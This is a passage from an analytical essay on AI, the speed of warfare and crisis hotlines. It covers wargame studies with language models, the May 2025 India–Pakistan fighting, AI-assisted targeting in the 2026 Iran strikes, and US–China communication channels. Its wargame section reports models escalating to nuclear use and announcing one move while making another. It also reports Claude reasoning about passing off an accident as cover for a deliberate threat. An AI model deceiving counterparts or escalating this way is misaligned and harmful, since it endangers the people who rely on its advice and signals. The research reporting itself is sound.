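More reassuringly, another experiment in the same study found that experts were less likely to take military action when AI, rather than people, had analysed the intelligence. Patriot crews in 2003 trusted their equipment too much, but these experts had no missile approaching and could be sceptical without immediate danger. A cabinet that hesitates over a computer's warning may gain time to ask the adversary about it, though it may also hesitate when the warning is right.

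### Language models as players

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, compared people and language models in the same simulated crisis. They recruited 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or research and put them into 48 teams. The teams advised the American president in a scenario set in 2026, in which a US aircraft carrier and its escorts met many small Chinese militia vessels near Taiwan. The US ships had a new AI-enabled weapon, and the teams had to recommend when it could fire. In the next move, whatever a team had recommended, the president had used the weapon, and it had misfired and killed militia members.

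The researchers varied the weapon's stated accuracy, the crew's training and whether China tried to escalate or to keep the status quo after the weapon's mistake. Only China's behaviour had a measurable effect on how the human teams responded. This is mildly encouraging for crisis communication, because a government can change its own conduct during a crisis much more easily than it can change its adversary's equipment.

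Three OpenAI models played the same game separately, each writing the dialogue of a whole imaginary team. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The more capable models were less like the humans by this measure. They were more inclined to use the AI weapon to select targets, but all three models also favoured holding fire unless the other side fired first. Describing the imaginary players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

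Small changes to a model's instructions could have unexpected effects. The president's briefing told players to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when its prompt included these priorities. The instruction to protect lives may have outweighed the one to avoid escalation, but a commander who added the priorities to make the model more cautious would have had the opposite result. Lamparth and colleagues advised against using such models for real military decisions.

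Also in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) considered such studies too short or too simple to show how reputations develop. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, a model made a public announcement and chose one of 30 moves, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The move could differ from the announcement.

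The models used nuclear weapons much more readily than any government since 1945. Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. The mildest move any of them made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7 per cent of moves.

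Nuclear threats rarely made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, which included threats as well as attacks.

### Announcements and accidents in Payne's games

The models could announce one move and make another, so Payne measured how reliable their announcements were. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when its moves were at the low end of the scale. In the middle, 70 per cent of its moves went further than it had announced, and at the top 60 per cent did. An opponent that learned to trust Claude early in a crisis would often have been misled when the stakes were highest. Gemini's moves matched its announcements only half the time overall.

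Payne also built accidents into the game. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen move with a more aggressive one, and only the model whose move had changed knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a nuclear move it had already chosen.

Opponents could not tell these accidents from deliberate moves, and the models sometimes tried to exploit this. In one game, Claude described its own accident in its written reasoning as possible cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. A government that has had a real accident may likewise prefer to say nothing if it thinks looking reckless will help, leaving its adversary without an explanation that might have calmed it.

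Time limits sharply changed how some of the models behaved. Payne scored moves on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's highest move typically scored 175, and the model lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, its highest move typically scored 900, and it won six out of eight. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, whose storylines may explain part of the difference.

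These deadlines limited the number of turns left before a defeat became final, but they didn't make the models decide faster, since each turn followed the same steps. The result therefore provides little evidence about speed itself. It is still relevant to Horowitz's concern about governments that fear losing a conventional war quickly, because a leader facing fast machines might believe he has only hours to avoid defeat.

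### What the rules of a game can produce

League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected similar results in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* but did not get them at first. They had AI players control two nuclear powers in a border crisis, setting their own goals and describing their moves in their own words. The players made some demonstrations with nuclear weapons but avoided war. When League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear attacks began only after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

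League and Dawson suspect that a game's goals, rather than the models themselves, may cause escalation. Others blame the models' training text, which contains more about threats and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson acknowledge that they ran each version too few times to decide between these explanations. Their games also differed from Payne's in two ways at once, because his models chose from a list and competed to win.

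Payne's models never made a concession, although eight of the 30 options were concessions. A program that picked at random would have made about 170 in the roughly 650 choices the models faced, so the list of options alone is unlikely to explain the result. The goal of winning is a more likely explanation. A real government can give up a disputed islet and still do well overall, but a player in a contest for territory has little reason to give anything up.

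*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests whether the language of the prompt changes a model's advice in a crisis. The model advises a country called Alpha, which is competing with Beta for a fictional resource. The researchers script nine rounds of worsening crisis and ask the model to choose only the tenth and final move, so a difference between languages cannot come from its earlier choices. But only Alpha has nuclear weapons, and launching them eliminates Beta and ends the game, so Alpha faces no retaliation. A recommendation to launch under these rules would be weak evidence of what the same model would advise if the opponent also had nuclear weapons.

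Running a game more times doesn't solve this problem. League and Dawson point out that a thousand runs of one model precisely measure how that model plays that game, including any bias it has. In another set of their games, on the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. The model seemed to be repeating history rather than responding to the situation, which would be a serious fault in an adviser during a new kind of crisis.

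All these experiments with language models concern strategic advice, such as whether a president should order a blockade or make a nuclear threat. The software in an autonomous submersible has a much narrower task, such as deciding whether a sound comes from a warship, and may not include a language model. Payne's results are therefore not evidence that autonomous weapons would start shooting.

These experiments are more relevant to decision-support systems, but even there a person decides whether to follow the advice. None of them tested how a human leader would decide when given a language model's advice. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experts were wary of acting on intelligence that AI had analysed, and leaders might be equally wary of a model that recommended a nuclear strike. They might also become less wary after the model had been right about smaller things for months.

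### The same fight with and without a channel

None of these studies compared the same fight with and without a working channel between the governments, or ran it at different machine speeds. In several of them, a message could not have changed the outcome:

| Study | What a side could tell its adversary | Whether the adversary could respond to it |
|---|---|---|
| Lin-Greenberg | Protests and warnings, as part of a plan | No, the game ended with the plan |
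| CSIS | Diplomatic messages, chosen from a menu | No, a script made Purple escalate every round |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Diplomatic steps, chosen from a menu | No, the researchers assigned China's behaviour at random |
| Payne | A public announcement every turn | Yes, from the next turn |

RAND's main findings cover signals that players sent through autonomy settings, but not messages between governments. League and Dawson allowed freeform moves, which could include messages, but they report only whether the players escalated. Payne measured communication most directly, but his models could always make announcements, so he could not compare their behaviour with and without that option.

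A direct test would put human leaders in charge of two countries while a computer ran the fighting between their machines. Half the games would have a working hotline and half would not. The machines would fight one engagement every 30 minutes in some games and one every two minutes in others. Researchers would then count how often a leader ordered wider attacks. If the argument about speed is right, the results might look like these invented figures:

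| Pace of fighting | Wider attacks without a hotline | Wider attacks with a hotline |
|---|---|---|
| One engagement every 30 minutes | 60% | 30% |
| One engagement every two minutes | 60% | 55% |

The hotline halves the danger in the slow fight but barely reduces it in the fast one. If it helped equally at both speeds, that would weaken the argument. Horowitz's doubts would seem more plausible if leaders rarely widened the war at either speed.

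Researchers would need about 120 games of each of the four kinds, or roughly 470 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the pattern in the table. At four people per game, Lin-Greenberg's average, that would take nearly 1,900 players. Language models could play the games much more cheaply, but the results would show how language models use a hotline rather than how people do. A cheaper experiment with people could give each player a scripted adversary that stopped fighting if it received a convincing explanation in time. Researchers could then vary the speed and the hotline without recruiting a second team, although they would have to decide in advance what counted as convincing.

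## What happened to communication in recent wars

Real wars are poor experiments because nobody can fight the same war both with and without a hotline. But the people in them can lose their lives or their offices, which no wargame can reproduce. Three recent wars are relevant to the argument about machines: four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, the American and Israeli war with Iran that began in February 2026, and Russia's war in Ukraine. Useful questions about each are how much machines decided, which channels were open, how long first contact took, who carried the messages, and what stopped the fighting or failed to stop it.

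### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied any role. Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups, and the two countries fought until the afternoon of 10 May. Fewer than 200 people died, according to *Four Days in May* (2025), an early history from the Stimson Center, an American research institute. Neither side seems to have sent a crewed aircraft into the other's airspace. They used missiles, artillery and, for the first time in their rivalry, large numbers of attack drones.

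People made nearly all the decisions. Indian officials counted several hundred drone attacks in the first two nights, and the Indian press described most of the drones as cheap and said they cluttered radar screens and probed air defences. India reportedly replied with two Israeli-made models, the Harpy and the Harop. A Harpy circles until it detects a radar signal, then dives on the source. An officer decides when to launch it and over what area, but nobody approves the specific target, so it counts as an autonomous weapon system. With a Harop, an operator normally watches through its camera and can call off the attack.

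For *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, McClafferty (2026) interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials and reconstructed the last day of the crisis almost hour by hour. The table combines her times with the Stimson Center's, all in Indian time, which is half an hour ahead of Pakistan's.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 May, after midnight | India strikes nine sites and apparently loses several aircraft within hours |
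| 7–8 May, overnight | Drones attack places in northern and western India |
| 8 May, morning | India attacks Pakistani air-defence radars |
| 8–9 May, overnight | Both sides send more drones |
| 9 May, about 9:30 p.m. | US Vice President JD Vance telephones the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi |
| 10 May, from about midnight | Each side fires missiles at the other's air bases |
| 8:30 a.m. | US Secretary of State Marco Rubio speaks to Pakistan's army chief |
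| 9:15 a.m. | Pakistan's director general of military operations calls his Indian counterpart, who does not pick up |
| About noon | Pakistan's foreign minister repeats the request through his country's mission in New Delhi |
| 1:15 p.m. | The two directors general speak |
| 3:30 p.m. | They speak again and agree on a ceasefire |
| 5 p.m. | The ceasefire takes effect |

The directors general run each army's operations and have a dedicated telephone line. India says it tried to use the line on 7 May to explain its first strikes, and that Pakistan turned the approach down and promised a severe response. Three days later Pakistan's general could not get through, reportedly because his counterpart, Rajiv Ghai, was in a meeting. He waited four hours, or more than six if the 1:15 call did not take place. (McClafferty cites no source for it.)

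By 11:30, India's foreign minister was telling Rubio that any ceasefire proposal had to come over the line between the generals, according to a Hindustan Times article that McClafferty cites. Yet the generals did not speak for almost two more hours. General Ghai was in a meeting, and India would have called him out of it if it had been in a hurry. India had just carried out its most effective strikes of the conflict and may have preferred to wait. Many of McClafferty's interviewees said that the line works only when political leaders are ready to stop fighting.

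### Denials and the last night

India and Pakistan fought about six rounds in three days, so leaders usually had half a day to talk before the next round, which was enough time even if a reply took six hours.

India's and Pakistan's public statements did more harm than the pace of the fighting. After the drone attacks on the night of 7 May, India hit back at radars in Pakistan and announced that it had replied "in the same domain, with the same intensity". But Pakistan's military denied having sent any drones. Pakistanis who believed the denial could not see India's attack as a reply, and their chief military spokesman said India had "lost the plot". Some of the targets were in Karachi and Lahore, Pakistan's largest cities, so even Pakistanis who doubted the denial might have thought the reply excessive. India had chosen a limited target and explained the limit, as George would have advised,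 but the signal failed because the two publics disagreed about what had happened the night before.

Forged recordings added to the confusion. Some showed Indian officials apologising to Pakistan, and others showed Pakistani leaders conceding defeat. McClafferty's interviewees on both sides found it hard to tell authentic reports from unreliable ones.

In the first hours of 10 May, the moves came too quickly for either government to ask the other for an explanation and wait for the answer. Shortly after midnight, Indian defences apparently intercepted a Pakistani ballistic missile about 130 kilometres inside India. India began striking air bases at about 1:40 a.m., and Indian officials said that missile attacks on their own bases began the same minute. At 2:15 Pakistan's spokesman claimed that India had fired six missiles that landed on Indian territory, but the Stimson Center found no evidence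 of this. He may have been preparing an excuse for Pakistan's missiles, or Pakistan may have misread signs that an Indian attack was coming.

One of India's targets, Nur Khan air base, is in the same large military area as the headquarters that plans the use of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, though the two are over a kilometre apart. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that the strike was not aimed at anything nuclear, and an Indian air marshal said the aim was to "strike where it would hurt". Pakistani commanders could have seen the strike as the start of an attempt to cut them off from their nuclear forces. Later that morning, reports said that Pakistan's prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls those forces, but the defence minister denied it a few hours later. If leaders in Islamabad did fear such an attempt, a strike on a target chosen by a person was starting to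 cause inadvertent escalation.

### Who arranged the ceasefire

The two governments still disagree about much of the conflict:

| | India's account | Pakistan's account |
|---|---|---|
| Drone attacks on India, 7–9 May | Pakistan sent them in waves | Pakistan sent none before the last night |
| India's attacks on radars | A measured reply | Fresh aggression |
| Pakistan's call on 10 May | Indian air strikes forced Pakistan to ask for a halt | Pakistan accepted a ceasefire after American diplomacy |
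| The ceasefire | The two militaries agreed it between themselves | The United States and other countries helped to broker it |

*IAF pounding of air bases*, an article in the Indian magazine Open, gives the Indian view that Pakistan called because of the damage to its bases. India's announcement of the ceasefire did not mention the United States, although President Trump had claimed the credit half an hour earlier. Both accounts can be true, since Rubio had persuaded Pakistan to seek a ceasefire before its general first tried to call, and the generals then settled the terms on their line.

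An official involved in the diplomacy, quoted by Egypt Independent, said that the United States had also given Pakistan "assurances" that India would keep to the agreement. Pakistan had little reason to trust a promise directly from India, but India would have had to answer to Washington if it broke one that Washington had passed on.

Outside help came late. On 8 May Vance called the conflict "none of our business". He telephoned Modi the next day, after what CNN described as alarming intelligence, and the heaviest strikes of the conflict began about four hours later. Even a timely message can have no effect if the recipient wants to hit back first. At around the time of the call, Pakistan's military spokesman was rejecting appeals to stop and promising an answer "in our own timing".

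The ceasefire held, but only after the first night. AP's *India and Pakistan ceasefire shaken by overnight fighting in disputed Kashmir region* (2025) describes fighting that night, and Oneindia's *Here's How India, Pakistan Worked Out Ceasefire Deal* relays Indian reports of Pakistani drones over Kashmir and Gujarat within hours of the ceasefire. People on the ground cannot tell by looking at a drone whether its crew had not yet heard of the ceasefire or someone sent it in deliberate violation.

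The generals were due to speak again at noon on 12 May but did not do so until about five. The Week's *'Short, impolite' chat* (2025) reports that Pakistan wanted to raise subjects that India thought were outside the officers' military mandate. Both sides were available and had a line to talk on, but they spent the five hours disagreeing about the agenda.

### How AI chose targets in Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. U.S. Central Command, which ran the American campaign, has acknowledged using various AI tools to handle data. The command hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). By 9 April the total had passed 13,000, according to Central Command figures cited by Vision of Humanity, a peace research website.

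The first day's rate averaged one target every 86 seconds, or nearly 70 in the 100 minutes of the earlier example. Over the 39 days before a truce in April, the average was about one every four minutes, or 23 in 100 minutes. One side in a real war has matched the example's faster pace, although its strikes were not really separate engagements that each needed an explanation.

The evidence on what the software did is uneven. The main system was Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir developed out of Project Maven. The Decoder, a technology news site, relays a Washington Post report that Maven, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Post relied on three people familiar with the system, according to OODA Loop. In June the US government confirmed the use of a second model, telling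 a court that its forces had used Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, in strikes on Iran. The government was defending the gas turbines at an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Elon Musk's AI Tool Grok Was Used in Strikes Against Iran* (2026) explains, so it had a reason to stress how useful Grok had been. Noon Post's *How AI Is Powering U.S. Strikes on Iran* (2026) found no confirmation by late March that Israel had used AI directly in its strikes.

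These were decision-support systems, and GZERO Media reports that a human still made the final decision on each target. We can infer little from the rate of strikes about how long anyone considered each one. If one officer had approved all of the first day's targets as they came up, without a break, he would have had 86 seconds per target, while ten officers sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes per target. Planners also prepare for an opening day long in advance, so officers could have approved many fixed targets weeks earlier.

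Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says that finding 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 analysts six months, while one person did the equivalent for Iran in two weeks, according to an opinion article in Rudaw. If that person worked 40-hour weeks, each target got less than five minutes. Sankar sells the system, so his account deserves some suspicion, and even if it is right, it does not show how many of the 1,000 targets were mistakes.

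*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that the public discussion misunderstands AI's part in the strikes. It says the harder question is how far militaries are trading deliberation for speed. The American military had apparently come to depend on the faster pace. Hours before the bombing, the Trump administration banned Anthropic from government systems, but The Decoder reports that the military kept using Claude because it had become too important to remove.

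### Talking while bombing

American and Iranian envoys had been negotiating indirectly through Oman in the weeks before the attack, most recently in Geneva in late February, so a channel was open and in use when Trump ordered the bombing. The war began because two governments decided to start it, not because of slow messages or software.

The first strikes also made communication harder. According to India TV (2026), they hit the compound of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and reportedly killed him. He had been the only person who could commit Iran to an agreement, and a government that kills its adversary's leader has to wait for a successor to get an authoritative answer. People chose to make that attack, though faster targeting may have made it easier to carry out.

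Diplomacy went on around the fighting for months:

| Date in 2026 | Fighting | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| About 8 April | A truce takes effect | Vance leads an American team to talks in Pakistan that month |
| About the end of May | | Negotiators draft a 60-day extension |
| 3–5 June | Iranian strikes kill one person at Kuwait's main airport; the United States hits coastal radars | |
| 7 June | | Iran confirms that a Pakistani minister has brought a letter to Tehran |
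| 10–11 June | The United States bombs Iran; Iran fires at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan | |
| 17 June | | The two sides reach an interim agreement |
| 25–28 June | A projectile hits a cargo ship in the Strait of Hormuz, and both sides attack again | |
| By 29 June | Both agree to halt | They plan to resume talks in Qatar |
| 8–9 July | The United States hits more than 90 sites overnight | |
| 10 July | Trump has declared the ceasefire over | Technical talks continue |

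Pakistan and Qatar carried many of the messages, some very slowly. The letter of 7 June from Pakistan's prime minister to Iran's new supreme leader travelled with the Pakistani interior minister, according to insider.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report that draws on Bloomberg. Leaders caused longer delays than couriers did. When the draft extension was ready, Trump told the mediators he wanted a few days to think. An American official quoted in enikos.gr's *Μέση Ανατολή* said Trump first wanted to be sure Iran would sign and to see how Americans reacted to the terms.

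A faster communication line would not have resolved the disagreements between the United States and Iran. In early June, talks stalled over billions of dollars of frozen Iranian assets and Israel's fighting with Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon. A month later, according to Semafor's *US, Iran continue negotiations despite recent strikes*, Iran wanted to control traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States wanted Iran to give up its missiles and its support for armed groups abroad.

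Each side also used force to bargain. The strikes of 10 and 11 June followed a warning from Trump that Iran would "pay the price" for stalled negotiations, according to AP's *US launches new strikes on Iran* (2026). Six days later the two sides had an interim agreement. Trump may conclude that the bombing worked, although negotiators had drafted much of a deal before the strikes. Software that keeps a list of targets ready makes such strikes easier to order at short notice, so it could tempt a leader to bomb when talks stall. That would damage diplomacy even if negotiators could keep pace with the fighting. There is no evidence yet that the software had this effect in Iran.

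The incident of 25 June looks most like the kind of crisis that a quick explanation might have contained. The interim agreement was eight days old when an Iranian projectile hit the ship. Each government then accused the other of breaking the truce, according to 444's *Az Egyesült Államok és Irán újra megállapodott a támadások leállításáról* (2026), a Hungarian report based on Reuters. American aircraft struck the Iranian coast in response, according to *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes* (D'Urso, 2026), and early on 28 June, almost three days after the ship was hit, Iran attacked American forces in Kuwait and Bahrain. Both governments had ways to ask for and give an explanation, since negotiators had met in Switzerland shortly before and mediators were available.

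The strikes had halted again by 29 June, but for little more than a week. Newsbeast's *Τραμπ* reports that after the strikes of 8 and 9 July, Trump wrote that Iran had asked to continue the talks and he had agreed, but that the ceasefire was over. In this war, talks and bombing continued together because neither government treated one as a reason to stop the other.

### Ukraine

The armies fighting in Ukraine have gone further in letting machines carry out the last part of an attack. Both sides jam radio links heavily, so many attack drones carry software that can finish an attack without a pilot's signal. The pilot still chooses the target vehicle on a screen, but the software then keeps the camera locked on it and flies the drone the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the link. Some developers claim their drones can do more. In 2023 the Ukrainian company that makes the Saker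 Scout drone told New Scientist magazine that the drone had found and attacked Russian vehicles on its own, on a small scale. The claim rests on the company's word, and the company has a commercial interest in making it.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 drones from trucks near Russian air bases, destroying or damaging bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said that when some drones lost their signal, software kept them flying along planned routes. Although Ukraine had just attacked part of Russia's nuclear forces with conventional, partly autonomous weapons, Russian and Ukrainian delegations met in Istanbul the next day, as planned, and agreed to exchange prisoners and the bodies of thousands of soldiers.

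The two governments failed to agree on a ceasefire because they wanted incompatible things. They found it easier to agree on prisoner exchanges, since both sides gained from them whatever happened at the front. Talks about prisoners can continue at almost any pace of fighting, but they do little to slow it.

### Speed and unwillingness

Comparing the time a message needed with the time before the next large attack can help show whether slow communication or unwillingness prevented an explanation. If the message needed less time, slowness was not the obstacle. The message times in the table are rough estimates.

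| Episode | Time before the next large attack | Time a message needed | Was speed the obstacle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, 7–9 May 2025 | About half a day | Hours | No |
| India and Pakistan, first hours of 10 May | Under an hour | Hours | Probably |
| Iran, 28 February 2026 | Under two minutes between targets | Hours or days | No, because the attackers did not want to stop |
| Strait of Hormuz, from 25 June 2026 | Almost three days until Iran attacked American bases | Hours | Probably not |

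The comparison is crude because speed can also affect how willing leaders are to talk, and the table would not show this as a problem of speed. A president who expects to destroy 1,000 targets in a day may see less reason to negotiate first, and a government that has just lost them may be too angry or disorganised to answer.

These wars test only part of the argument. People ordered the campaigns and chose when to pause them. India and Pakistan used many drones, but few picked their own targets. In Iran, only the American side is known to have used AI to find targets on this scale. Horowitz and colleagues thought that speed on one side might even give its leaders more time, and Trump could take days over a draft because Iran had no way to overwhelm his forces in the meantime. If both militaries were this fast, their leaders might not be able to wait that long.

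Both wars also depended on outsiders, who need time too. American officials took two days to decide that the fighting between India and Pakistan concerned the United States, and most of another day to help end it. India could leave a call unanswered for four hours because people on both sides still decided when to attack next. Two forces that returned each other's fire automatically, at one engagement every two minutes, would have fought 120 engagements in those four hours.

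## Hotlines and incident channels

A hotline is a link that two governments set up in advance so that neither has to look for a telephone number, a cipher or an interpreter in a crisis. It speeds up a reply only if someone at the other end picks up and can speak for their government. Pakistan's director general of military operations had a dedicated line to his Indian counterpart in May 2025 and still waited hours for an answer. In most known failures, as in that one, the equipment worked but the people at the other end would not or could not answer.

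### How a hotline works

The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 ran over a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. A Danish bulldozer driver and a Finnish farmer with a plough are each said to have cut the cable by accident. In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits, which came into service in 1978.

The recipient of a message also has to know that it is genuine. Operators combined each text with random characters on a punched tape, and operators at the other end removed them with an identical tape. They used each tape only once, and the embassies delivered new ones. A forger without the tape could produce little but gibberish. The method also meant that neither government had to show the other how its own secret ciphers worked. Operators exchanged test messages every hour, so they would soon notice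 a broken circuit or an unattended terminal.

Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated the message. This kept senders from distorting their own meaning through a bad translation, although the recipient's staff could still misjudge the tone. Officers and translators watched the American terminal day and night. They could acknowledge a message from Moscow, but only the president could answer it, so it had to reach him first.

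When the hotline was first needed, it ended in the Pentagon, and nobody had connected it to the White House. Robert McNamara, then the American defence secretary, later recalled that a general telephoned him on the morning of 5 June 1967 to ask what to do with a message from Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier. McNamara told the general to have the line connected.

A hotline needs a person with the authority to answer, who ideally also knows what happened and can order forces to stop. One person rarely has all three. A president can order forces to stop but may never have heard of the ship involved, while an officer who knows where the ship is may not be allowed to make promises about it.

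### Leaders, ministries and commanders

Governments have set up lines at several levels, and each level has a different weakness.

| | Leaders | Defence ministries | Commanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Washington–Moscow line | US–China Defence Telephone Link | US–Russian line over Syria |
| Opened | 1963 | 2008 | 2015 |
| Form | Written messages | Calls arranged on request | Frequent telephone calls |
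| What the people on it can do | Commit their governments | Explain policy and pass on warnings | Move or stop particular aircraft |
| What they may lack | Facts about a single incident | Facts, and sometimes command of the forces | Authority to bargain |

Officials normally arrange calls on the US–China link beforehand, so either side can prevent one by not agreeing to a time. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's Asia coordinator, said in 2021 that the few times Americans had tried their hotlines with China, the telephone had rung for hours in an empty room. Even an answered call may not reach someone who can give orders. The American defence secretary is in the chain of command, but China's defence minister mostly handles relations with other militaries. The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands the troops.

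The line over Syria connected the American-led coalition's air operations centre in Qatar with Russia's air base at Hmeimim. Officers used it, often daily, to keep their aircraft out of each other's way. Routine calls are good preparation for urgent ones because the officers get to know each other. But this familiarity did harm at Deir ez-Zor in 2016, when the Russians would give their warning only to the officer they knew. Twice in 2017, Russia announced that it was suspending the arrangement in protest at American attacks on Syrian government forces, though contact between the two militaries continued.

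### "Not our people" at Khasham

On the night of 7 February 2018, several hundred pro-government fighters attacked a gas plant near Khasham, Syria, where a few dozen American soldiers were stationed with their Kurdish-led allies. Many of the fighters were Russians employed by Wagner, a private military company. American officers had watched the force gather, and they telephoned the Russian command in Syria before and during the attack. The Russian command told them the fighters were not theirs. Jim Mattis, then the defence secretary, later told senators that after this assurance he ordered the force to be annihilated. American aircraft and artillery fired for about three hours. No American was hurt. Estimates of the number of attackers killed vary widely, up to about 300.

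Unlike most callers in this history, the American officers got an answer in time to use it, but the answer was misleading and the call did not stop the attack. Russian officers may not have known what Wagner was doing, may have lacked the power to stop it, or may have preferred to deny it.

Moscow had disowned the force, which probably made the aftermath easier because it had no need to avenge it. The Russian foreign ministry took about a week to concede that a few Russian citizens might have died. The two nuclear powers avoided a crisis over what was probably the deadliest clash between Americans and Russians since the Cold War.

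Governments can disown uncrewed weapons more easily, because losing one kills no crew whose relatives might talk to journalists. A government that disowns a drone on the hotline leaves the other side free to shoot it down, and both may be content with that. But the denial is useless after the drone has sunk a ship, because the government can hardly apologise for a weapon it claims not to own, or promise to recall it.

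### The call that China declined

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had drifted across the United States. American officials called it a surveillance balloon, while Chinese officials said it was a civilian research craft blown off course. The Pentagon immediately requested a secure call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry said the Americans had not created the proper atmosphere for talks between the two militaries. By this official account, China refused the call as a protest, much as a government might withdraw an ambassador.

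Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, puts more weight on how the Chinese state works. She says low-ranking officers are not free to take the initiative with Americans, and nobody wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". So an unanswered call may mean only that Beijing has not yet decided what to say.

Some Chinese officials and scholars also object to such lines in principle. They argue that a hotline encourages risky conduct, much as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver to speed (economists call this moral hazard). American captains may sail closer to China's coast if they expect a phone call to smooth over a collision than if they fear nobody will answer.

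A deliberate choice by China's leaders, whether to punish Washington or to keep American crews nervous, explains the 14-month silence better than a slow bureaucracy does. Bureaucracy could explain a delay of days or weeks, but the two countries' defence ministers held no substantive talks until April 2024, five months after Biden and Xi had agreed to restore military contacts. China also attributed part of the gap to US sanctions on Wei's successor.

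The basic moral hazard argument is sound, but little evidence supports it. A hotline that halved the danger of each patrol would increase the overall danger only if it led the United States to more than double its patrols. American ships and aircraft kept operating near China throughout those 14 months, so the prospect of a ministerial call probably wasn't why they were there.

The refusal did little damage, because the wrecked balloon posed no further danger and senior diplomats from the two countries met in Munich two weeks later. But if Freeman is right about how Chinese officials decide, such delays are part of how the system works, and they could last much longer than a clash between machines.

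### A missile nobody mentioned

India's silence in March 2022 is harder to explain as a protest, since India had caused the incident. On the evening of 9 March, an Indian air force unit launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile during what the government later described as routine maintenance. The missile, which carried no warhead, flew for about seven minutes and crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu, some 124 kilometres beyond the border, without killing anyone. Pakistan's military announced the flight the next day, and India acknowledged the launch on 11 March. That August, the air force dismissed three officers for not following procedure.

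Bloomberg reported soon after the launch that India had not used the hotline between the two militaries. It also reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile in return, but held back because something about the launch looked wrong. Both claims came from unnamed people.

Several explanations are plausible. The unit may have needed time to find out what it had done, and officials may have feared embarrassment or hoped that the missile had landed unnoticed. The line may also have been awkward to use. It belongs to the directors general of military operations, who are army officers. The missile belonged to the air force, so the news had to pass from one service to the other before anyone could call. India and Pakistan's agreement to warn each other of missile tests covers only ballistic missiles.

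No call could have reached Islamabad during the missile's seven-minute flight. But a short message in the next half hour could have arrived while Pakistani officers were deciding how to respond. India did not need to know the cause to say that the launch was unintended and the missile unarmed.

### The US–China channel of September 2026

The newest arrangement is specifically about AI. Just before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Lonergan, American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. According to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but each government published its own summary of what the leaders had settled.

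The American and Chinese summaries are almost the same, but they use different names for AI. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry announcing a channel for "AI incidents" and a "China-US AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use it. In ordinary usage, "superintelligence" means a system far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an accident could argue that the channel did not cover the simple software in a drone.

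The channel has no means of enforcement or verification. Lonergan therefore treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more predictable without limiting their forces. Beijing has been careful not to present it as more than that. On 28 September a journalist suggested to Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, that the arrangement reflected the American preference for narrow warnings over broad rules. Guo did not address the comparison in his reply, which the Russian news agency Sputnik published. He called for the United Nations to play the main role in governing AI, and said that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States through channels such as the new dialogue.

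### What the two texts leave open

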